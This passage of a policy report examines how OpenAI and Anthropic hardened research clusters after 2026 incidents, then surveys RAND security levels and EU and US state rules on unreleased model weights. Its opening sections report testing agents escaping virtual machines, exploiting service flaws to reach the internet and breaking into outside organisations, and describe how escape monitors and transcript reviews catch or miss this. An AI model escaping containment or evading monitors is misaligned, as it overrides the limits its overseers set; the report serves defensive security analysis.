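OpenAI had reduced the cluster's outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The testing agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. Most companies would hesitate to switch off such services. A human intruder in the cluster could have looked for the same flaws, so fixing them also protects model weights.

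The agents also escaped from virtual machines, software that imitates a separate computer to isolate a workload from the real one. OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was judging its own defences with its own models.

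One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the underlying error was fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but that no new version had been released. The usual advice to install the latest version, or to wait a few days before updating, therefore doesn't protect against this kind of flaw.

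OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and described its new approach on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet. According to ETV Bharat, they practise browsing and searching on an "offline world" of saved web pages. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to search and click on an old copy of a website about as well as on the real one, but it can't learn from anything that changes from hour to hour.

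By 18 November OpenAI was running research models in sandboxes and virtual machines, behind perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also monitored every internal deployment that used tools, whereas in August it had monitored all tool use only for Astra.

OpenAI's research cluster is now more isolated than a public service can be. But researchers still need to reach it from their own computers, and an attacker who takes over a researcher's account may try to use that access to take data out. Approvals and limits on outgoing data therefore matter as much as before.

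Cutting the cluster off from the internet isolates it less than air-gapping, which physically separates a data centre from outside networks. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said air-gapping would require research teams to work at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

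OpenAI may also reverse the change. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI did not specify those safeguards. This condition makes sense for guarding against misbehaving models but less sense for protecting weights, because a better-behaved model is no harder to steal. If OpenAI reconnects its clusters once it trusts its models, human thieves will also regain a possible route to the weights.

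Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's measures

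Anthropic's trouble in July had a different cause. Its models broke into outside organisations during hacking tests because a partner's test environment had internet access that should have been off. The company said its internal security had not contributed, which seems fair. But the weak point was a partner with access to unreleased models, as with the contractors who reached Mythos Preview.

On 31 August Anthropic described its own changes. It had paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It admitted it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It acts faster than OpenAI's 30-minute alerts, but the two systems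 cover different work.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

The measures that matter most for weights came earlier. In April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. It reasoned that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of agents had outgrown its methods of controlling access. Where necessary, this effort took priority over research. The main results were:

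- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before they communicate
- the removal of old configurations and shared services
- tighter isolation of workloads, and better detection of unexpected behaviour on its machines

This list overlaps heavily with OpenAI's, but theft was among Anthropic's stated reasons. Including automated accounts in the first item is important, because a company that limits only its employees' access may leave thousands of agents and scheduled jobs with permission to read the weights. Anthropic seems to have been late to block outbound traffic by default, which OpenAI's 2024 design already did, although Anthropic had its bandwidth cap. Blocking by default is not enough on its own, since the models in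 OpenAI's July test had no direct internet access and got out anyway.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for the effort, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. OpenAI described its own burden mainly as paused training and extra computing, so the two companies' figures are hard to compare.

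Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a list of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also keep the API key outside the environment where the model works, which protects against people as well as models because malicious code in that environment can't steal the key.

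In October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet. The evidence is thin because it comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### Searching the old transcripts

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its account of 9 September (date from Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

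In the wider search, software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of those searched, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is encouraging, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and it would not have seen an incident that left none of the signs the software looked for.

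Anthropic had the records of the January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Google similarly had logs of Ding's uploads for more than a year before anyone searched them. Before the fourth incident was public, critics in the US Congress noted in a letter on the website of Rep. Casar's office that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and they argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

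Anthropic has since tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this behaviour. New monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have caught two of the three. These results probably overstate how well the monitors would do on new incidents, because the company already understands the ones it tested. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

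## Proposals to hold research environments to nation-state-grade security

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened security on their research clusters considerably in 2026, but Anthropic does not design its protections to stop states that can chain together unknown software flaws. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, describe the protections probably needed to stop such states. Several groups have since proposed ways to reach those levels. They disagree about which models to protect first, how soon companies could reach the levels and how much governments would have to do.

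### What SL4 and SL5 require

Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it, and some of the rules that would change research most already appear in SL3. Weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot make further copies on their own. Copying a full model requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and only 20 people can make such copies. Up to 50 people may work on the weights directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits the output.

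RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) breaks these rules because it gives full access to the weights. A company whose researchers use such software on its best model therefore falls short of SL3 as written. However, RAND intended its lists as benchmarks and allows that a company might reach the same goal another way.

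At SL4, weights stay in physically isolated setups, which can be one machine or a whole data centre. Hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, limits the total data that can leave over the network to around 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 140 megabytes a day, roughly a seventh of the strictest cap considered for Anthropic. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leave, or five after fourfold compression.

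The connections run through specialised chips that cannot execute arbitrary code. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that other staff can see and block them. The delay is meant to stop an intruder who controls several employees' accounts, like the one who approved a malicious LiteLLM release with a second maintainer's token. RAND also recommends four independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the others fail, and a security team of about 100 people.

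SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a program uses it. A protected area of the chip creates a key that never leaves that area, and the weights arrive encrypted with that key. Only code that the company has audited and signed can decrypt them, run the model and return its answer. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. This would prevent a thief from waiting for a job to decrypt the weights and then stealing them, which encrypting checkpoints alone does not.

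The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks and were not ready for production. Confidential computing also suits serving models better than research, because a company can audit a serving program once and run it for weeks, while a researcher may need to run a program written an hour earlier.

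SL5 goes further by disconnecting the weights from outside networks. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, including on paper. Several people must review each transfer, which travels on encrypted media that hold at most about a hundredth of the model. For a one-terabyte model, the monthly limit is 12 times what SL4 lets out over the network, so the protection comes mostly from the reviewers. Armed guards protect the site, staff inspect the devices inside about once a week, and nobody works with the system alone. All software must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source.

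RAND expects training, and some or all research, to take place on such a network. For other uses it proposes tamperproof devices that hold the weights and can run and fine-tune the model but never output them, though RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

RAND's estimates of time and difficulty are qualitative. It warned that some SL5 measures might take years, that the remaining engineering needed more research and development, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. A company that has to rise several security levels within a few years should therefore start the slowest measures early. The experts agreed less about the benefits. Some thought limits on output were incredibly useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought the limits were ineffective and severely harmed that work.

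### A researcher's day

The table follows a researcher who wants to record what happens inside an unreleased model as it answers questions, and then fine-tune a variant. The "today" column combines controls that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, so it describes neither company exactly. The SL5 column applies RAND's rules to her tasks, which involves some inference.

| Step | Today | At SL5 | Change |
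| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log in | Managed laptop and physical key, from an approved network | Guarded site, no phone, a colleague always present | Large |
| Get access to weights | Give a reason, get a second person's approval | Same, if she is among the few who qualify | Fewer people qualify |
| Add an analysis tool | Install it, perhaps from an internal mirror | Wait for the company to build or vet it and carry it in | Large |
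| Run her code on the model | Isolated job in the cluster | Her own code on the isolated network | Small |
| Save the recordings | Cluster storage | Storage on the isolated network | Small |
| Show a colleague a chart | Post it in chat | Bring the colleague in, or have several people review the chart | Large |
| Fine-tune a variant | Job reads the weights and writes new ones | Isolated network, or a device with limited settings | Depends on the method |
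| Fix a crash at night | Log in remotely | Go to the site with a colleague | Large |

Running the experiment changes least, because RAND's proposal lets engineers run any code inside an isolated network. Nearly all the difficulty is in moving things in and out. Recording one layer of a model over a million tokens produces an estimated 20 gigabytes, so two and a half recordings would use up the whole company's monthly allowance. The researcher therefore has to analyze the data inside the network, using tools and computing power the company has already put there.

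An interpretability researcher could not easily avoid this by using a restricted interface. RAND sketches one that accepts numerical inputs and returns only the output of the model's final layer, with a matching function for training. That may be enough for fine-tuning, but it does not expose the intermediate layers the researcher wants to study.

Fine-tuning a model through a sealed device requires a loss function, a formula that scores the model's output so that training can improve it. RAND warns that an engineer who can choose any loss function can use the scores to extract the weights. The device must therefore allow only approved loss functions, but researchers often want to try new ones.

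RAND's middle option, running any code behind an output limit, is difficult to apply to smaller models. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size per year, and gives the example of 50 researchers with a quota of one gigabyte a month each. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 1% of a 60-terabyte model. If the model were one terabyte, an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it in 20 months, or in five with fourfold compression. Meeting the 1% limit for that model would leave each researcher about 17 megabytes a month, enough for charts but not for recordings.

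RAND wrote its security levels before coding agents did much AI research. If researchers want an agent's help inside the isolated network, the model behind the agent has to run there too. The SL5 Task Force's draft would keep AI-run experiments away from the model weights, so researchers might have to do the most sensitive parts of their work without agents.

### Protecting internal models first

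*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which companies would jointly commit, in their published safety policies, to a stronger default security standard for any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one. The minimum would be roughly SL4.

To find these models, a company would list every model it uses internally, including variants, and run an automated check to decide which need a full evaluation. The risk assessment would cover the model's abilities, the internal systems it can access, what a thief could do with it and, for a variant, what researchers had changed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires extra safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, whether or not OpenAI releases them. According to the essay, this rule misses models that nobody evaluates and those just below the threshold.

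Starting with a few models limits the cost and lets the company learn from them before extending the controls to others. The company also does not have to interrupt service to customers.

Guarding internal models more strictly than public ones adds little security for some of the models the essay lists. A "helpful-only" variant differs from the public model mainly in lacking safeguards. If the company guards the variant at SL4 and the public model at SL3, a thief can steal the public model and train away its safeguards. Differential security helps most when the internal model has abilities that the public one lacks.

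Internal models are also technically the hardest to start with, because researchers need more flexible access than customers do. The internal period can also be too short to build an SL4 cluster, as it was for Mythos Preview, at six weeks. A company would need a permanent secure zone that new models enter during training, and it would have to decide what happens to the copies inside once a model goes on sale.

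### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is designing for whole data centres. It says it wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people do its technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, so companies and auditors who already know the catalogue do not have to learn a new one. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* includes a physical bandwidth limit around the enclosure that holds the weights, meant to work even if every other measure fails. This follows the same reasoning as RAND's hardware limit.

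The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also describes problems the group has not solved. If nobody can secure the fast connections between data centres, companies would have to carry large transfers on physical media, which according to the paper would severely constrain or rule out training spread over several sites. The group also doesn't know whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time, or whether its checks on what a chip is running can handle fine-tuning and interpretability work.

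In May 2025 Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years, because AI might soon match human experts. Given Anthropic's doubts about building isolated networks that quickly, the Task Force's date of 2028 or 2029 seems more realistic, but AI may already match human experts by then.

NIST is also working on standards. In July 2026 it published a first draft of an analysis of AI data centre security. The agenda for its workshop that month listed the Task Force's overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until an AI-specific standard exists. That is quicker than waiting for SL5, but the paper notes that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked electronic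 signals.

### Vetting, secure rooms and the government's part

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, makes the case for government involvement in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He argues that companies bear only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages their models, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. He wants the US government to develop the necessary tools over the next few years, even if nobody has to use them yet, so that companies could adopt them quickly if a model became important enough.

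His programme would include:

- screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, possibly with changes to employment law
- faster security clearances for key employees, so that agencies can share secret warnings with them
- quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider logins
- government-owned SL5 data centres, run with companies and costing tens of billions of dollars

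A company cannot easily buy security testing that matches an intelligence agency's, because commercial testers have fewer undisclosed vulnerabilities to use, and no supplier can sell classified warnings about a foreign operation. One drawback of getting this help from intelligence agencies is that they would learn where each company's defences are weak.

Nevo proposes first building small facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. These could protect a model whose dangers became clear only after training, but they would do little for ordinary research. The differential security proposal would instead start with internal models, and it also calls for technical and financial support from the US government.

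At SL3, RAND recommends screening anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. At SL4, it recommends a vetting programme for people with direct access, comparable to the one the US military uses for those who handle nuclear weapons. Thiergart thinks ordinary US clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many irreplaceable technical staff who are not US citizens. She wants a new system that is open to anyone who passes its checks. She therefore disagrees with Nevo less about whether to screen staff than about whether government procedures can be adapted quickly enough.

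She is similarly sceptical about moving engineers to remote sites next to the data centres, because few want to go. A company could instead build secure rooms at its existing offices, connected only to an isolated network. US intelligence agencies already have construction rules for such rooms, covering walls, access and electronic signals. The Task Force would apply only some of those rules, depending on the threat. For example, a room where people discuss training methods needs thick soundproofing, but one that only protects weights may not, because weights are too large to leak through overheard speech.

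### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to protect

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended its framework for securing model weights to the methods used to make models. The report drew on 20 experts and defined five levels that match the original ones. Each level builds on the protections for weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of these methods. A company can choose different levels for the two, for instance SL4 for weights and the second level for its methods.

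A company can keep model weights, which are large files, on a few servers, but a research method is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. If a clear explanation of the method takes ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes, someone could send out about 33,000 copies a day under Anthropic's strictest hypothetical cap of one gigabyte a day. An employee who has read the explanation can pass it on without a network connection, and the company can't revoke her knowledge when she leaves.

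Important methods can also be easy to leak. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the most valuable methods in the field. The study's participants said it is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation. They rated people as the greatest risk, including honest employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

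A stolen method takes more work to use than stolen weights, but it can improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that put its owner two years ahead would cut the computing needed to one-eighth.

Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with written access lists, and bans personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face rules on foreign travel, reporting relationships and where they may work remotely. The fifth bans remote work on these methods, requires clearance or equivalent checks for work on some of them,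 and may house researchers on site.

These rules conflict with research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across projects. Thiergart expects the strict compartments typical of US government programmes to reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that the loss is severe at the top two levels and leave each company to judge whether protecting its secrets justifies it. Some of their experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

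AI assistants can undermine compartments the same way they can expose code in staff chat. The company has to give the assistant the permissions of the person asking, or people could use it to get around the compartments.

### Whether researchers would follow the rules

Researchers tend to work around controls that slow them down, so a strict rule can leave a company less secure than a milder one that people follow. Earlier cases support this objection. Google employees scanned each other's badges to satisfy an attendance rule, and OpenAI gave more people access to its compartmentalised projects after staff found the original restrictions too tight.

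RAND recommends enforcing rules in software or hardware wherever possible instead of relying on people to remember them. It cites millions of emails that went to Mali instead of the US military because the addresses ended in .ml instead of .mil, a mistake that a mail system could block. Automatic enforcement works well for model weights because a researcher cannot ignore a cable's bandwidth limit, and an isolated network has no outside connection to misuse.

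Managers can still grant exceptions, for example to meet a product deadline. RAND therefore recommends giving the security team a veto at SL4 and forbidding exceptions at SL5, even when a system is down. A company would have to accept a long outage to show that it was committed to the SL5 rule.

The objection is much stronger for algorithmic secrets, because hardware cannot stop two colleagues from discussing a method over dinner. Protecting these secrets depends on staff cooperation. Staff who think a rule is pointless may move their conversations to private phones, where nobody can protect them, and some will stop sharing ideas altogether.

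*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes regularly asking staff what they need in a more secure workplace, and offering counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working to security and safety teams. Asking staff would help a company find rules that cause trouble without adding much protection. Flexible working would still conflict with the SL5 rules, which forbid working from home on the most sensitive tasks.

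The burden would also fall unevenly across staff. If only 50 people work directly with the weights, the company can pay them well, give them good facilities and rotate them through other work. Everybody else can use restricted interfaces, if these are fast enough that people do not ask for direct access. But even well-treated researchers can leave for a rival with looser rules. Companies could reduce that risk by raising their standards together, although staff could still move to a company that had not joined.

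## Laws, codes and company policies that cover models before release

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that apply to AI models before release, while RAND's levels and the SL5 Task Force's draft are voluntary. The EU's rules come closest to specifying how a company should protect an unreleased model's weights. The three state laws mostly require a company to publish its own security plan and follow it.

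### The EU's list of security measures

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to keep them adequately secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the details. Signing the Code is optional, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

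Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, but the Code sets no minimum strength. Anthropic's standard excludes employees who can request access to weights, so it is debatable whether it covers insiders in the Code's sense.

An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, including:

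- a registry of every device and location that stores them
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months
- limits on the output of programs that can read the weights
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without such protections
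- background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably get it

The registry would help with the stray snapshots and laptop copies that make research environments hard to protect. A company must keep these measures in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so the requirement covers even forgotten snapshots.

The Code lets companies replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for an outdated model, but the Code's security chapter doesn't explain how to compare a variant that is weak overall but unusually good at, say, biology.

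The timing of reports is a bigger gap. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model, including its security measures, by the time the model goes on the market. If a company first uses the model internally for six months, the AI Office may not get a report on it until those six months are over. A model that never goes on sale, as Anthropic plans for Model 2, may never get its own report. The AI Office might still learn something about such models, because each report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

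It is also unclear how far the Act itself applies to internal use. Delaney and colleagues call its applicability "less clear-cut" than that of the American laws, but they note that the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory, which supports a broad reading.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law therefore applies before a company has finished training its first such model.

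A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

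The law doesn't define "unreleased". A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights secret, so the word probably covers these models as well as internal ones. On that reading, a company must describe how it protects both, but it doesn't have to protect its research copies to the same standard as its production copies.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't set a minimum standard for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the group adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. This is largely right, but the company must publicly justify any material change within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading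 statements about how it follows its framework.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises that no more than 50 people can copy its weights and then gives access to a 51st, it has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. A company that promises only "appropriate access controls" takes much less risk. The argument for this approach is that lawmakers can't easily write technical rules that stay sensible when models and attacks change every few months. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to a basic duty such as knowing where copies of the weights are.

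The revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded start-up that kept every model for its own research might have too little revenue to need a framework, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy could therefore copy an unreleased model from a research cluster without the lab having to report it, and by the time somebody was hurt, it would be too late to contain the theft. The unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access apparently took no weights and hurt nobody, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report that case either. The EU's Code is stricter because it counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a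 signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

An earlier version of the bill was tougher. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

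### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it in 2025 for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, a loose minimum standard. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) replaced that text with duties close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

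The new version still improves on SB 53. A company must describe its practices "in detail", which makes a vague framework harder to defend. A new office in the state's financial services department will receive the reports, and it can write rules and consider more reporting requirements. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York defines an incident the same way, so most weight thefts would still go unreported. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs.

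Illinois copied the same template and added an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the third such state law, on 6 July 2026, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

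An auditor could check whether a company's approvals and access limits work as described, which outsiders can't tell from a published framework. But the audit measures the company against its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The EU's Code calls for outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate.

| Rule | Duty for unreleased models | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
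| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Meet listed security objectives | AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Office of Emergency Services gets reports, Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same, "in detail" | New office gets reports, Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
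| Illinois SB 315 | Same, with an annual audit | Auditor, state emergency agency, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

All three states use the $500 million revenue threshold for their main duties. The EU's duties depend mainly on a model's capabilities.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million, while a $1 million penalty is about 26 minutes of revenue. A state could seek penalties for several violations, but the total would probably still be small compared with the cost of serious security work. The state laws therefore depend mostly on companies' concern for their reputations.

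### What companies promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies voluntarily agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The companies' own policies are more detailed but treat internal use differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest rule. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes a clause that requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". Including expected capabilities matters because training can take months, and a company that waited for the final tests would leave the weights poorly protected until then. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it moved work on Astra to more secure environments before concluding that the model was at the Critical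 level.

The clause leaves out models just below that level, which the essay's proposal for differential security would cover. According to the essay, details of the extra safeguards were also vague or missing, though OpenAI has since described some of them.

Anthropic bases its security standard mainly on a model's capabilities, so the standard can apply before release. According to Delaney and colleagues, version 3.0 of its policy also treats the risk of AI systems sabotaging work inside the company as a separate threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses internal use more narrowly. Version 3.0 gives examples of safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. Those safeguards address a misbehaving model, so they don't necessarily stop an employee from copying the weights.

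*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, assesses how much such policies commit companies to do. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect an impossible standard.

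The safeguards category, which includes security against model theft, had a median score of 21%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company with strong security and a short policy could score badly. The scoring involved judgement, and they published the quotes and reasoning behind all 780 scores so others can check them. Some of the scores are also out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The frameworks' vague language still matters because California can now penalise a company for breaking its framework, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

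### Would any rule limit who can copy the weights?

Suppose a company lets 300 employees copy the weights of an unreleased model. RAND would allow 20 at SL3. Would any of the rules require the company to reduce the number?

| Rule or policy | Would it require a limit? | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Yes, for signatories | No number, and the company may substitute another measure |
| SB 53 | No | The company only has to keep to a limit it has promised |
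| RAISE Act | No | Same, although the new office could ask for the number |
| SB 315 | No | An auditor would check only a limit the company has promised |
| OpenAI's policy | Not explicitly | Extra safeguards at the Critical level, with no stated number |
| Anthropic's policy | No published number | Each person needs a colleague's approval for temporary access |

The EU's Code is the only one of the four sets of rules that addresses the question directly. The company would have to justify access for all 300 people and review it every six months. It could argue that output limits and alerts achieve the same objective even with 300 people having access, and the AI Office would have to decide whether they do. But the AI Office would probably not see the argument until the company put the model on the market.

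Under SB 53, the company could write in its framework that it gives access to "authorised staff" and authorise all 300. If it added another 300 the next year, it would still be following the framework. New York's requirement for detail might lead it to publish more about its approval process, but not necessarily how many people it approves.

The entry for Anthropic combines its policy with its published controls, which limit how long a person has access but not how many people may request it. The time limits are useful, but if 300 people have temporary access, a thief can still target any of their 300 accounts.

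### Enforcement and what stays hidden

The rules have had little time to work. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since 2 August 2026. No penalty under either seems to have been made public. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

Even an active regulator would see little of what happens in a research cluster. California's large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the new office must agree to the schedule. The summaries cover risks from using a model internally, so a company could reasonably leave out the risk that somebody steals a stored copy. Neither state routinely receives the full assessments, lists of who can access weights, or security logs.

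Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their model reports without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The AI Office can also request information and access to models. Companies keep the registry of weight copies internal, but the AI Office could presumably ask for it. Delaney and colleagues want the confidential figures on staff access to come with information on monitoring, vetting and security violations. They also want a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close much of the reporting gap before release.

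The public sees less than regulators do, because California and New York exempt the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, and companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but a state could publish the number of people with access to model weights, perhaps in broad ranges, without helping a thief much. California's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

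Employees may notice problems that regulators can't see. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A researcher who finds model weights on a colleague's laptop may not belong to this group. She can still report a violation under the state's general whistleblower law, but there may be no violation if the company's framework doesn't forbid keeping weights on laptops.

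## What hardening costs in research time

The state laws let each company decide how much security to build, and companies have a strong reason to build less because security slows research. Anthropic gave one of the few dated examples of this slowdown in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026.

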